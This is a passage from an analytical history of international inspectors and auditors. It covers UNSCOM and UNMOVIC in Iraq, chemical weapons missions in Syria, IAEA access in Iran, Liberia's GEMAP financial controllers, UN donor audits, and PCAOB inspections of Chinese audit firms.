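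Governments lent UNSCOM almost all of its staff and kept paying them. *Observations and Lessons Learned*, a retrospective by UNMOVIC, the body that replaced UNSCOM, says many people expected the work to take no more than a year or so. Borrowing staff made sense for such a short job, especially as much of the expertise was in national defence laboratories. The inspectors were told to take no orders from any government, but an engineer on loan for a few weeks still depended on his own government for his salary and his next promotion.

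With these people, UNSCOM supervised the destruction of many chemical weapons and found enough evidence of biological work to make Iraq reveal parts of that programme. Iraq admitted in the mid-1990s that it had been hiding things. It had also destroyed weapons and records with no inspectors present, so it could no longer prove what it had destroyed. The inspectors grew more suspicious, and Iraq concluded that nothing it did would end the economic sanctions.

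### Spying under UN cover

UNSCOM eavesdropped on Iraqi security units to find hidden weapons, and what it heard was also valuable to anyone who wanted to overthrow Saddam Hussein. In January, Gellman (1999) reported in the Washington Post that the UN Secretary-General, Kofi Annan, had seen what he considered convincing evidence that inspectors had helped collect intelligence for American efforts to undermine the regime. *'Spying' by UNSCOM Denied* (Lippman and Goshko, 1999) reported that American officials denied having worked with UNSCOM to bring Saddam down and said they had received intelligence from the inspectors only as a byproduct of the search for weapons.

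That defence did not cover what a further article by Gellman (1999) reported in March, that American intelligence services had for three years placed agents and equipment in UNSCOM's teams to listen to the Iraqi military, without UNSCOM's knowledge. Technicians hid antennas in equipment they installed and ran, and used them to intercept messages between Iraqi commanders. Arms Control Association's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime* notes that this information was unrelated to UNSCOM's task. In CBS News' *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?*, a White House spokesman insisted that everything the United States did was to support UNSCOM, but would not discuss whether UNSCOM had known.

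UNSCOM's chairman could have refused to share information, at the risk of losing American help, but he could do nothing about antennas that people with another employer had installed without his knowledge. Private bargains of this kind also prevent the remedies in Bernheim and Whinston's model from working.

UNSCOM's inspectors had already left Iraq when the reports appeared. They left in December 1998, just before American and British air strikes, and never went back. Iraq had long accused them of spying and, according to the Arms Control Association, had used the charge as an excuse to expel first the American inspectors and then everyone else. The reports showed that the charge was at least partly true, which made it very hard to revive UNSCOM. Arms Control Association coverage at the time suggested that the reports might have damaged UNSCOM's credibility beyond repair.

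### What UNMOVIC changed

In December 1999 the Council replaced UNSCOM with the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC). Hans Blix, the former head of the IAEA, became its executive chairman. His organisational plan (United Nations, 2000) responded directly to the scandal.

| Matter | UNSCOM | UNMOVIC |
|---|---|---|
| Employer | Mostly national governments | The UN, whose staff may not take instructions from any government |
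| Pay | From the inspectors' own governments | From the UN |
| Funds | Until 1996, governments' contributions and some frozen Iraqi assets | A small share of the money from Iraq's oil exports |
| Intelligence | Some passed from inspectors to governments | Governments could supply it but could expect none in return |
| Inspection and analysis | The same small headquarters staff did both | Separate divisions |
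| Advisers to the chairman | Special commissioners | A college of 16 commissioners, meeting at least every three months |

Governments could still lend experts free of charge, but only in special circumstances and with the chairman's approval. He appointed the staff, reported to the Council every three months and could ask it for guidance at any time.

The Washington Institute, an American think tank, criticised the new arrangement for giving the Council a much larger role in running the inspectorate. It thought the emphasis had moved from controlling Iraq to supervising the chairman, and that UNMOVIC could succeed only if the Council supported it. The worry was reasonable, because UNMOVIC no longer depended on a few generous governments and so relied more on the Council as a whole, which was already divided. Inside Defense reported that China, France, Malaysia and Russia abstained on the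 resolution that created UNMOVIC.

Iraq kept the new inspectors out until November 2002. Before then, according to UNMOVIC, Iraq worked on missiles that the Council had banned. Blix's teams then inspected for less than four months. The Council could not agree on how much longer to give them, and in March 2003 the United States and Britain invaded without its approval. The invading forces found no stockpiles of banned weapons. The independence of UNMOVIC's staff did not oblige any government to wait for their findings.

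In its list of lessons, UNMOVIC called for inspectors to be completely independent and for the Council's permanent members to be united, and warned that an inspected state would probably exploit any split. It also credited the inspections with deterring Iraq from restarting its programmes. The inspectors had an interest in that conclusion, although senior Iraqis had said much the same in interviews.

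### The joint mission in Syria

In August 2013 a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people. The United States threatened to bomb Syrian government forces, then agreed with Russia, Syria's ally, that Syria would give up its chemical weapons instead. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans them. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) checks that members comply.

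The OPCW had chemical inspectors, and the UN had experience of working in wars. They formed a joint mission, which the Security Council authorised in October. Ban Ki-moon told the Council in the United Nations' *Letter dated 13 October 2013 from the Secretary-General* (2013) that, after close consultation with the OPCW's director-general, Ahmet Üzümcü, he intended to appoint Sigrid Kaag, a Dutch UN official, to lead it. He said she would "work directly for me and the Director General of the OPCW", according to UN News' *Ban appoints Sigrid Kaag to head up joint OPCW-UN mission in Syria*. She was in charge of both organisations' staff on the ground, and each set up a trust fund to help pay for the mission, according to the Khaleej Times.

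Kaag's two superiors had little reason to give her conflicting orders, although they could have. Both wanted the chemicals out of Syria by mid-2014, and the United States and Russia had already agreed on the plan. China's salt inspectors had also been lucky to have superiors who wanted the same thing. The mission closed on 30 September 2014, after destroying nearly all of Syria's declared stockpile.

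The joint mission did the job its superiors had agreed on, but that job was narrower than disarming Syria, which had not declared its whole chemical weapons programme. Ynetnews was already reporting doubts about the declaration that year. In March 2025, after the fall of Bashar al-Assad's government, the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, told the Security Council it was "undeniable" that his government had left part of the programme out and had gone on using chemical weapons (Global Issues, *Post-Assad Syria faces critical test over eliminating chemical weapons*, 2025).

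### Who used the weapons?

From 2014 an OPCW fact-finding mission investigated reports of new attacks. It could determine whether someone had used a chemical weapon but not who. In August 2015 the Security Council unanimously created the Joint Investigative Mechanism to name those responsible. The UN and the OPCW ran it, and it reported to the Council.

By the end of 2016 the mechanism had blamed Syrian government forces for three chlorine attacks and the Islamic State group for one attack with mustard gas. In October 2017 it concluded that the government had used sarin at the town of Khan Shaykhun, where dozens of people had died that April. It also blamed Islamic State for a second mustard attack.

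Russia had voted for the mechanism, but it vetoed an extension on 24 October, two days before the Khan Shaykhun report came out. It said the Council should read the report first. After the report was published, Russia vetoed two more drafts, on 16 and 17 November, and the mechanism closed.

Russia complained mainly that the investigators had never been to Khan Shaykhun. It also complained that they had taken no samples when they visited the Syrian air base connected with the attack, and that they had relied on witnesses and samples from people close to the rebels. It said nobody could vouch for who had handled the samples on the way to the laboratory. Russia suggested that somebody had set the bomb off on the ground.

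The investigators answered that an armed group controlled the town and that the danger of going there outweighed what they could still learn months later. Samples from the town that the Syrian government itself had handed over also contained sarin. Impurities in the sarin matched an ingredient from Syria's old stockpile, which the OPCW had sampled.

The sarin's chemistry is strong evidence of where it came from, although a prompt visit to the crater would have helped establish how it reached the town, for which the chemistry is weaker evidence. But if a finding is worthless without a visit, whoever controls the site can prevent any useful finding by making the site too dangerous to reach.

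The vetoes also show the danger of a short mandate. The Council had to renew the mechanism each year, so any of the five permanent members could in effect dismiss the investigators by vetoing the renewal. Honest reporting was already harder to sustain in the earlier road example, where only two authorities could each dismiss the engineer.

In June 2018 Britain and its allies asked a special session of the OPCW's member states, where no state has a veto, to have the OPCW's staff identify the attackers in Syria. The proposal needed two-thirds of the votes cast and passed by 82 to 24, or 77%. Russia objected that the Convention lets the OPCW establish facts but leaves assigning blame to the Security Council, and that the majority was rewriting a treaty by vote. Supporters replied that the Convention makes the members' conference responsible for compliance. They said that naming an attacker took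 no power from the Council, which would still decide on sanctions or force.

The new team issued its first report in April 2020 and blamed the Syrian air force for three attacks. Majority voting had avoided the veto, but it also allowed the states that lost the vote to call the team a tool of those that won. The OPCW still sends its monthly reports on Syria's disarmament to both its own executive council and the Security Council.

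### Four bodies for one nuclear deal

In July 2015 Iran agreed with China, France, Germany, Russia, Britain, the United States and the European Union to limit its nuclear programme in return for sanctions relief. The UN Security Council endorsed the deal in *Resolution 2231 (2015)*. Four bodies divided the supervision.

| Body | Main role |
|---|---|
| IAEA inspectors | Check Iran's compliance and ask for access to suspicious places |
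| IAEA Board of Governors (35 states) | Receives the IAEA's reports and can refer Iran to the Security Council for breaking its safeguards agreement |
| Security Council | Receives reports in parallel with the Board, and controls the return of UN sanctions |
| Joint Commission (Iran and the seven other parties) | Handles disputes about access, approves certain nuclear work and reviews nuclear purchases |

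The Joint Commission did not supervise the inspectors or keep staff in Iran to check the IAEA's work. The IAEA was not a party to the deal and worked in Iran under its own legal authority, though it took on some tasks that went beyond its earlier understandings with Iran (Carnegie Endowment, 2015).

Iran promised to accept 130 to 150 designated inspectors and generally to allow nationals of any country with which it had diplomatic relations. This left it free to refuse Americans, since it had no diplomatic relations with the United States. The rule made it harder for a hostile government to place its own people in the teams, but the United States could still learn the IAEA's findings through its seat on the agency's Board.

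### The 24-day procedure

Suppose the IAEA suspected that Iran was doing secret nuclear work in an undeclared warehouse. The IAEA first had to tell Iran why it was concerned and ask for an explanation. The deal set no deadline for this exchange. If the explanation did not settle the matter, the IAEA could request access, giving its reasons in writing. The deal's time limit ran from that request.

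If the IAEA made its request on 1 March, it and Iran had 14 days, until 15 March, to agree on arrangements. Iran could offer an alternative to a visit, provided it let the IAEA verify that nothing forbidden was going on. The text does not make clear whether an agreed alternative also had to be completed within those 14 days.

If Iran and the IAEA had not agreed by 15 March, Iran had to consult the members of the Joint Commission and try to reach a solution with the IAEA. The members had to meet within three days of a request, according to EEAS's *Annex IV*, the part of the deal that sets out the Commission's rules. If there was still no agreement, the members could "advise" on what Iran must do, either by consensus or with five votes out of eight. This stage could last at most seven days, until 22 March. Iran then had three days to carry out the advice, so the process would end by 25 March,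 24 days after the IAEA's request.

Each party, including Iran, had one vote. Iran Watch's *How Will Inspections Work in Iran under the Nuclear Deal?* notes that Iran, Russia and China could not block a decision unless a Western member joined them. But the rule required five votes in favour, so if those three did not support a request, it failed unless the United States, Britain, France, Germany and the EU all voted yes, and even one abstention among them was enough to defeat it.

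The rule became much less useful to the Western members when the United States left the deal in 2018. The Commission had no quorum requirement, so the remaining members could meet without the Americans, but a decision still needed five votes and only four Western members were left. From then on, Britain, France, Germany and the EU needed Russia or China to vote with them against Iran.

Critics had wanted inspectors to go anywhere at any time. The Bipartisan Policy Center contrasted the final text with the outline of April 2015, which had simply required Iran to grant access to suspicious sites. Alterman, writing for an Israeli research institute, added that the governments might not be eager to force the issue. The 24-day delay probably mattered less for work with uranium, which leaves traces that are hard to remove. Inspectors later found uranium traces at undeclared Iranian sites and investigated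 them for years. The delay would be a much bigger problem for computer modelling of a bomb, because someone can move or wipe a computer in an afternoon.

### A veto in reverse

The drafters of the deal knew that Russia or China might later veto new sanctions on Iran, so they reversed the usual procedure. If a state in the deal complained that another party had seriously broken it, the Council had 30 days to adopt a resolution keeping the old sanctions lifted. Otherwise the sanctions would return automatically, a procedure that became known as "snapback". A permanent member could therefore restore the sanctions by vetoing that resolution, but could not use its veto to block their return.

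The deal handled nuclear purchases in a similar way. If the Joint Commission recommended a sale to Iran, the sale counted as approved unless the Council voted to reject it within five working days, so a deadlocked Council could not block it.

Britain, France and Germany triggered snapback in August 2025, and the UN sanctions on Iran returned on 27 September. Russia and China say that snapback was invalid and that the sanctions ended for good on 18 October 2025, when Resolution 2231 was due to expire. Under its own terms, the resolution does not expire if snapback has already taken place, so the dispute depends on whether the three European states could lawfully use it.

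The reversed veto brought back the sanctions but not the people meant to monitor them. Monitoring was the job of a Council committee and a panel of outside experts, and both needed Council members' cooperation. In September 2026, Arab News' *UN sanctions committee paralyzed as nuclear watchdog refers Iran to Security Council* (2026) reported that the committee had not met in the year since its return. It had no chair because Council members could not agree on one. Diplomats told The National that China and Russia had rejected eight candidates for the panel in April (*Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring*, 2026).

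On 17 September 2026 Russia and China vetoed an extension of the panel's mandate, although 11 of the 15 members voted for it. *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring* (The Times of Israel, 2026) reports that the American delegate, Jennifer Locetta, accused them of protecting their own dealings with Iran from scrutiny. Russia's ambassador replied that the draft had no legal basis, consistent with his government's view that the sanctions were void. The veto left no UN experts to report violations of the sanctions, which Britain and the United States still treated as binding on every country and Russia and China did not recognise.

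### Iran closes its sites

Iran's dispute with the IAEA began before snapback. On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's Board found that Iran was not complying with its safeguards obligations, because it had failed to explain the uranium traces. Israel started bombing Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and the United States soon joined in. The strikes destroyed or badly damaged Iran's three known working enrichment plants. Iran then suspended cooperation with the IAEA.

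Before the attacks, the IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to as much as 60%, according to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*. With further enrichment, this would be enough for ten nuclear weapons. The IAEA believes that more than 200 kg of it remains at one site, but nobody outside Iran has been able to check.

Inspectors regained some access for a while. In September 2025, Iran and the IAEA signed an agreement in Cairo about how inspectors might safely enter the bombed sites. That November, the IAEA (2025) reported that inspectors had visited many of the undamaged sites. A new war between the United States and Iran began on 28 February 2026. In June, the IAEA's director-general, Rafael Grossi, said that an interim deal between the two countries required Iran to admit inspectors. Iran insisted that key sites would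 stay closed until a final deal (The Jerusalem Post, *IAEA says US-Iran deal gives inspectors access to Iran*), and fighting soon resumed.

On 9 September 2026 the IAEA's Board voted by 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years. Russia, China and Niger voted against. After the earlier referral, in 2006, the Council ordered Iran to halt some of its nuclear work and later imposed sanctions (Arms Control Association, *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council*, 2026). This time Russia and China said the referral had no legal basis. Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group, a conflict research organisation, called the vote "an exercise in futility" (Khaleej Times, *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'*, 2026).

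By late November, the IAEA had inspected only the undamaged power station at Bushehr in the previous quarter, according to *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026). The United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" and said there was no technical obstacle to inspecting the bombed plants. Iran's ambassador to the IAEA had said in September that the strikes had made safe access materially impossible.

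Iran also argues that inspectors would help its enemies. According to Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي* (2026), Kazem Gharibabadi, a deputy foreign minister, said in November that the IAEA probably wanted to visit the damaged sites to find out how well American weapons had worked. Savage Minds' blog article *Iran’s Nuclear Standoff* adds that Iran has accused Grossi of passing sensitive information to the United States and Israel.

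None of these reports offers evidence for the accusation against Grossi, and his inspectors, unlike UNSCOM's, work for an international agency. The worry about damage reports is harder to dismiss. An accurate account of what survives at a bombed plant, or of where the uranium is now, could help a government plan another strike, and the United States sits on the Board that would receive it. But withholding that information would also protect Iran if it were moving the uranium towards a weapon. Grossi says that, without information and access, the IAEA cannot conclude that the material is still in peaceful use.

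Grossi has proposed restoring inspections in small technical steps that could begin before a peace agreement. Gharibabadi said Iran would not open the sites until its conditions were met and the war had ended permanently. On 29 November the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, Mohammad Eslami, said the IAEA could not demand inspections of the bombed plants while it refused to condemn the attacks on them.

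## Auditors of aid money, 2005 to 2026

Governments that are paying for a country's reconstruction can threaten to stop, whereas the IAEA cannot make Iran open a bombed plant. In 2005 donors used this threat to put foreign financial controllers, who could block payments, into Liberia's ministries and state companies. Many of these donors also fund the United Nations' aid work, through organisations that claim the right to choose their own auditors.

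### How Liberia came to sign

Liberia's civil war ended in 2003, and a transitional government of former warring factions and civilians was to run the country until elections in October 2005. VOA's *Liberian Government Corruption Probed* reported that ECOWAS, the West African regional bloc, had opened a corruption inquiry into the government at the request of its chairman, Gyude Bryant. The European Commission paid for audits of the central bank and five state enterprises, according to Human Rights Watch. Lyons (2005), in *GEMAP*, describes other scandals, including $2 million meant for civil servants' unpaid salaries that was spent on cars for politicians. The Mail & Guardian cited a UN estimate that corruption and incompetence had cost Liberia more than $30 million in a year, nearly half the national budget.

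In June 2005 the donors drafted a plan that would have put international supervisors with veto powers in key ministries, brought in foreign judges, and handed the port, the airport and the state fuel company to foreign managers. The Liberian government replied in July with its own plan, reproduced in The Perspective's *A Governance And Economic Management Assistance Program* (2005). This plan admitted that economic management had to change and offered a supervising committee with the World Bank or the IMF as co-chair. One foreigner and two Liberians would do the committee's daily work. But Liberians would keep final authority over spending, so the donors could see a bad payment being made but could not stop it.

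The International Contact Group on Liberia, which included the United States, Britain, the European Union, the African Union and ECOWAS, met every week to review the peace process. Bryant chaired the meetings, according to the United Nations' *Eighth progress report of the Secretary-General* (2005). On 8 September the group warned that Liberia could lose a $44 million package from the European Commission and other aid. Bryant told reporters the next day that he would not sign, but his government signed within a week. Agence France-Presse's *Liberia obeys donors and renounces thieving* (2005) quoted a European diplomat as saying that Bryant "had his arm twisted" in the United States.

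The final agreement, the Governance and Economic Management Assistance Program (GEMAP), dropped the foreign judges. It kept the foreign co-signers for three years, with an extension if Liberia did not meet its obligations.

### The second signature

If the port's managing director wants to buy tyres, he needs a voucher that shows what the port is buying, from whom and under which line of the budget. The foreign controller checks the voucher and the tender, and the port pays only if both men sign. The controller can therefore block the director's spending but cannot spend money himself. China's salt inspectors had worked under a similar rule. The League's commissioner in Austria had controlled a loan and the revenues pledged for it, whereas Liberia's controllers signed for the everyday spending of state companies.

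*Final Evaluation of USAID GEMAP Activities* (Cohen, Mohan and colleagues, 2010) found that the controllers considered their signature less important than the rules and manuals they wrote. But managers accepted the rules because of the signature. Controllers cut back petty cash, refused to sign for purchases that had skipped the tender rules, and stopped companies from paying staff in cash. Each worker now needed a bank account and a number, which made it harder to collect wages for workers who did not exist.

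Disputes went to the Economic Governance Steering Committee, which Liberia's president chaired (United States Institute of Peace, 2008). Donors and senior officials also sat on it, and the arrangement depended heavily on the president's support. When a controller and a managing director fell out, the president usually backed the controller, and either the director moved to another job or both left. But some directors were powerful enough to get the controller replaced.

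The controllers also needed oversight. The controller at the petroleum company took a potential local software dealer with him on a training trip to South Africa. His colleagues saw this as a conflict of interest and a breach of procedure, and he left Liberia before his contract ended, avoiding possible charges. Cohen and colleagues thought the American contractor that employed him should have dismissed him or made sure he stood trial.

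### The sovereignty objection

IRIN's *LIBERIA* (2005) quotes the information minister, William Allen, as saying that his government would not let foreigners "take over statutory responsibilities that Liberians should handle". He said that one Liberian's failure did not mean no other Liberian could do the job. Ellen Johnson Sirleaf, who was about to run for president, called the first draft "a financial receivership" that every Liberian would reject. Amos Sawyer, a former interim president, said it would make the country a "quasi-trust territory".

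Bryant planned to raise the matter with other African leaders. A source close to the donors told IRIN that several African governments feared donors would demand the same of any country with a reputation for corruption. However, ECOWAS had helped to draft the plan, so the region was not united.

Abou Moussa, the acting head of the UN mission, replied that the UN did not want a trusteeship but could not "close our eyes when things are going wrong". Alan Doss, later the UN's top official in Liberia, argued that fighting over public money had helped cause the war, which made GEMAP partly a way to prevent another one. Many Liberians agreed with the donors. The Catholic Church and most callers to Monrovia's commercial radio stations supported the draft. The government owed civil servants 18 months' pay at the time.

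Ministers had an obvious reason to dislike controls on their own spending, but this does not explain why Johnson Sirleaf and Sawyer, who were out of office, objected. The opponents also had a good legal argument. Lyons reports that supporters saw GEMAP as an ordinary agreement that Liberia had chosen to sign, while opponents could say that an unelected transitional government had no authority to bind its successors for years. The elected government largely settled this by accepting the programme. Johnson Sirleaf took office in January 2006 and, according to the United Nations, promised in her inaugural speech to comply with GEMAP and to make it "non-applicable in a reasonable period of time".

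### What the evaluators found

Cohen and colleagues credit the American-funded part of GEMAP with large gains. Government revenue rose 37% in 2006, and tax revenue rose from $139.8 million in 2007 to $190 million in 2009. The finance ministry processed payment vouchers in days instead of weeks. Checks on fuel purchases saved about $9.5 million in 2008–09, and the national budget was on time in 2009 and 2010 for the first time in decades.

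The 37% figure is weak evidence for co-signing. Cohen and colleagues attribute it mainly to bank payment slips, which made taxes harder to steal during collection, whereas a second signature protects money when it is spent. An elected president who supported reform had also just replaced the transitional government. Gilpin and Hsu note in *Is Liberia's Governance and Economic Management Assistance Program a "Necessary Intrusion?"* that observers were still debating in 2008 how much of the improvement was due to GEMAP.

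The ministry of mines is a rough comparison. It had a foreign adviser, but the government soon dropped his co-signing power because the ministry did not handle cash as the state companies did. The ministry reviewed 44 contracts and licences from the transitional period and cancelled five. But in May 2010 the campaign group Global Witness said that Liberia's audit commission had found unaccountable spending and worryingly secretive mining awards. Cohen and colleagues suggest that the lack of GEMAP's financial controls at the ministry might explain the spending, but say Global Witness gave no support for its statement.

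The foreign controllers handed their signing powers to Liberians in September and October 2009. Six months later the evaluators saw no slippage, and they thought highly of the new controllers. That was too soon to show that the controls would last, particularly while GEMAP's other advisers were still in the country. USAID, the American aid agency, had also commissioned this evaluation of its own programme. The evaluators complained that the programme's indicators mostly counted activities and provided little information about results.

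### The Auditor General

GEMAP also provided for an external audit agent to work at the national audit office, according to the summary of the signed text in *International Experts to Manage Liberia for Three Years* (Nanka, 2005). The European Commission later paid for an Auditor General, John Morlu, who took office in 2007. The president appointed him, but by law he reported to the legislature.

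He had no powers beyond reporting. The audit commission had no legal link to prosecutors or the courts, and the separate anti-corruption commission had too few staff and too narrow a remit to follow up everything he found. Johnson Sirleaf did not reappoint him when his term ended in 2011, and the European Commission could not keep him in the job, although it could free his salary from the government's control.

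Afghanistan's joint anti-corruption monitoring committee, created in 2010, had three Afghan and three international members, so neither side could outvote the other. It could investigate and publish recommendations, but it could not veto payments, so ministers who disliked its recommendations could continue spending.

### The UN's single audit principle

A donor to a UN organisation usually cannot appoint a co-signer. The organisation's governing body, made up of member states, appoints an external auditor, who has the exclusive right to audit the organisation's accounts under the "single audit principle". The principle is meant to prevent auditors from reaching different verdicts on the same accounts, and to keep any one government from using an audit to direct an international body.

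How much the single audit principle forbids is disputed. The UN's legal office holds that only oversight bodies mandated by the General Assembly may carry out any external audit, inspection, evaluation or investigation of the UN. Miranda Hita (2025) takes a narrower view in the expanded version of *Review of donor-led assessments of United Nations system organizations*, written for the Joint Inspection Unit, the UN's system-wide inspectorate. The financial regulations never use the term "single audit principle". They make the external auditor the "sole judge" of whether to accept management's certifications, which in his view rules out a second audit of the same financial statements and little else. He also points out that the UN already accepts many donor reviews that the legal office's reading would forbid.

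The narrower reading matters because an audit of a whole organisation may provide no information about one donor's grant. If an agency makes a million payments in a year and its auditor checks 1,000 of them at random, there is about an 82% chance that the auditor checks none of the 200 payments for one donor's project, so the agency can get a clean audit while somebody steals from that project.

American law deals with this by broadening the single audit. Under a 1996 act, the auditor of an organisation that receives federal grants must examine its overall accounts, its spending of federal money and its compliance with the grant terms. Federal agencies must then rely on that audit as far as it meets their needs. Under the UN's version, donors are also told to rely on one auditor, but that auditor does not have to examine their grants.

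The European Union negotiated its own compromise with the UN. Their framework agreement recognises the external auditors' exclusive role and commits the European Commission to relying on UN audits where they give enough assurance. It also lets the Commission check EU-funded activities on the spot and see the underlying documents. Because the agreement calls these checks "verifications", both sides can say that the single audit principle is intact.

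### Why donors want their own checks

Donors have to answer to their own parliaments, auditors and voters for money the UN spends. Their laws often require the same checks on every recipient, and the EU treats its money as EU funds even after a UN agency has it. Several major donors told Miranda Hita that they had limited trust in some UN internal auditors, whom they saw as understaffed, not fully independent of management, or unresponsive. Internal auditors choose their work based on risks to the whole organisation. Nearly half of the 28 organisations he covered do not publish their internal audit reports.

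The organisations reply that answering donors takes staff away from aid work and that much of the effort is wasted. *Donor-led assessments of the United Nations system organizations* (Achamkulangare and Bartsiotas, 2017), an earlier review for the same inspectorate, counted 205 assessments by individual donor governments between 2012 and 2014. Organisations told the reviewers that 60 to 70% of the information donors asked for was usually public already, though not always in the form the donor wanted.

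They also object on grounds of independence. The UN Charter forbids staff to take instructions from any government, and a few large donors can use funding conditions to shape an organisation's policies without persuading the other member states. Investigations are the most sensitive case. Some donors want to be told about suspected misconduct before an inquiry starts, and some invite UN staff to report it to them directly. Miranda Hita thinks donors should get no more than anonymised, general or statistical information about investigations, because details could expose witnesses or prejudice the case against an innocent person.

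That limit is reasonable while an inquiry is in progress, but if it were permanent, a donor could not find out whether a particular theft had involved its own money. The organisations have a stronger case on ordinary audits, where two donors may ask for the same procurement records a few months apart.

### The cost of checking twice

Miranda Hita found that the problem had grown since 2017. More than half of the largest organisations, with annual revenue over $4 billion, called donors' reporting and oversight conditions a "high burden". Almost 60% of all the organisations said they lacked the capacity to respond to these conditions.

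He could not calculate the total cost because the organisations gave him little information about it. Donors usually pay for their own auditors, but they often leave the organisation to pay for the staff who find documents, attend interviews and respond to the draft report. If the organisation covers this from its general funds, other donors are subsidising the audit. Some donors reimburse the cost of an extra audit only if their suspicions turn out to be unfounded.

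The opposite happens in Gailmard's model, where two overseers audit too little because each can read what the other finds. Donors to the UN do not regularly share their reviews, and a check on a Swedish grant gives Germany little assurance about a German one. Some donors assess organisations jointly through a network called MOPAN, but Achamkulangare and Bartsiotas found that members still did their own assessments of the same organisations and used MOPAN's as additional evidence.

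More specific arrangements have worked better. Climate funds approve an organisation faster if another climate fund has already accredited it. Australia and Britain have carried out joint reviews, and UN organisations have agreed to make a single check on each local partner that several of them fund.

Miranda Hita's main remedy is for internal auditors to audit individual grants at the donors' expense. If they were fully independent of management and had enough staff, they could do this, and donors would have no reason to send their own people. This would deal with the sampling problem directly, but donors would first have to trust the internal auditors. Many do not, even though donors sit on the governing bodies that could strengthen those auditors.

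The governing bodies often do not know what managers have agreed to. Miranda Hita found no organisation with a system for telling its governing body about the most significant oversight conditions in its funding agreements. He wants governing bodies to receive regular reports on these conditions by the end of 2027. He also wants a rule, by the end of 2026, that managers must get approval before they exempt a donor from paying the full cost of its checks.

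Such recommendations have a poor record. Most organisations accepted the 13 that the inspectorate made in 2017 and reported that they had carried them out, but Miranda Hita found that most organisations had implemented only two. Managers are also less able to refuse donors' conditions than they were in 2017. Voluntary contributions and other funding outside members' compulsory dues made up 80% of the UN system's revenue in 2023, and total funding fell that year. Organisations competing for the remaining money have been accepting onerous conditions to get it.

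## Private auditors and monitors under several regulators, 2002 to 2026

A company listed on a stock exchange usually hires and pays its own external auditor, unlike a UN organisation, whose member states choose the auditor. The company's auditor is a private firm that wants to be hired again, which gives it a reason to overlook problems. In 2002, after the collapse of the energy company Enron, the United States created a non-profit corporation, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), to oversee the auditors of its listed companies. The PCAOB can inspect and fine these auditors, and it works under the stock market regulator, the SEC.

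### How the PCAOB inspects a foreign firm

An audit firm in any country must register with the PCAOB if it audits a company whose shares trade in the United States. PCAOB inspectors choose a few of the firm's audits, read the work papers (the auditors' own record of what they checked and found) and question the people who did the work, but they do not repeat the audits. Suppose a company in Shanghai reports $50 million of goods in a warehouse. The work papers should show who counted the goods, when, and how the auditors dealt with any discrepancy. If the file contains only a letter from the company's managers, the inspectors will probably record a deficiency, even if all the goods are there.

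PCAOB inspections and investigations of audit firms abroad are second-tier oversight across a border, so they need the foreign government's consent. By 2022, more than 50 jurisdictions complied with them and only mainland China and Hong Kong did not, according to the SEC's *PCAOB Agreement with China on Audit Inspections and Investigations*.

China objected on grounds of sovereignty. A foreign official who inspects a firm in Beijing exercises public power there, and China's securities law, as amended in 2019, bars foreign regulators from gathering evidence directly in the country and anyone in China from sending them securities documents without permission. China also objected on grounds of secrecy, because the work papers for a state-owned company can include government contracts or other material that the state does not want foreigners to read.

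The secrecy argument has some force for a state oil company but very little for a restaurant chain. The sovereignty argument is harder to dismiss, but no Chinese company has to sell shares in New York. The SEC maintained that foreign companies that want American investors' money must follow American law.

### The delisting law and the 2022 protocol

American and Chinese regulators signed a memorandum in 2013, then negotiated for years over access to audit materials (Jones Day, *US and Chinese Regulators Sign Agreement on Access to Audit Materials*, 2022). Congress responded in 2020 by passing the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act. The act required the SEC to ban trading in a company if the PCAOB found for three consecutive years that a government was obstructing inspections of the company's auditor. The PCAOB made its first such finding on China and Hong Kong in 2021.

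The law penalised companies for something their government had done. An audit firm in Beijing could not hand over its files without breaking Chinese law, and its clients could not force it to. But China had a lot to lose if the companies left the American market. National Law Review's *PCAOB Signs Statement of Protocol* (2022) put the number of companies at about 200, and Mondaq's *PCAOB and China Sign Agreement on Audit Firm Inspections and Investigations* (2022) put the value of the securities at risk at about $1.5 trillion. Liberia's donors had used similar pressure in 2005, although they threatened the government's own income.

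On 26 August 2022 the PCAOB signed a protocol with China's securities regulator and finance ministry. The PCAOB's *Fact Sheet* (2022) lists three main terms. The PCAOB alone would choose the firms and audits to inspect, without consulting Chinese officials. Its inspectors would see complete work papers and could keep what they needed. They could also interview anyone who had worked on the audits.

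China's securities regulator described the arrangement differently. It said the two sides would coordinate their inspection plans in advance, the Americans would obtain the papers through Chinese regulators, and Chinese officials would take part in the interviews. Both accounts can be true, since a file can pass through a Chinese office and still arrive complete. The interviews are more worrying, because a junior auditor is unlikely to tell an American inspector about a powerful client's demands while an official of her own government is listening. The civil agents in Macedonia had worked under a similar arrangement, with Ottoman officers escorting them when peasants came to them with complaints.

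The inspectors worked in Hong Kong that autumn. In December the PCAOB announced that it had been given complete access for the first time, and it withdrew its finding against China.

### What the first inspections found

The PCAOB inspected eight audits in 2022, four at KPMG Huazhen, in mainland China, and four at PwC Hong Kong. Its staff found serious deficiencies in all four KPMG audits and three of the PwC audits. The PCAOB uses this category when its staff believe that a firm did not gather enough evidence to support its opinion, which does not necessarily mean that the company's accounts were wrong. The deficiencies concerned matters such as revenue, goodwill and the auditors' independence, according to CFO Dive.

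Four audits are too few to grade a firm, because if half of its audits had serious flaws, four chosen at random would all be flawed one time in 16. The PCAOB also deliberately included large state-owned companies and sensitive industries, which China had previously kept from it, so the audits it inspected were not typical. Its chair called the deficiencies unacceptable but said that high rates were "not unexpected" in a first inspection, according to the South China Morning Post's *US accounting regulator finds ‘unacceptable rate’ of shortcomings in mainland China audits* (2023).

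Thomson Reuters' *U.S. Inspections Show Unacceptable Rates of Problems* reports that the two firms had 40% of the market for auditing US-listed companies from mainland China and Hong Kong. For more than a decade, American investors had relied on such firms while the PCAOB could not properly inspect them.

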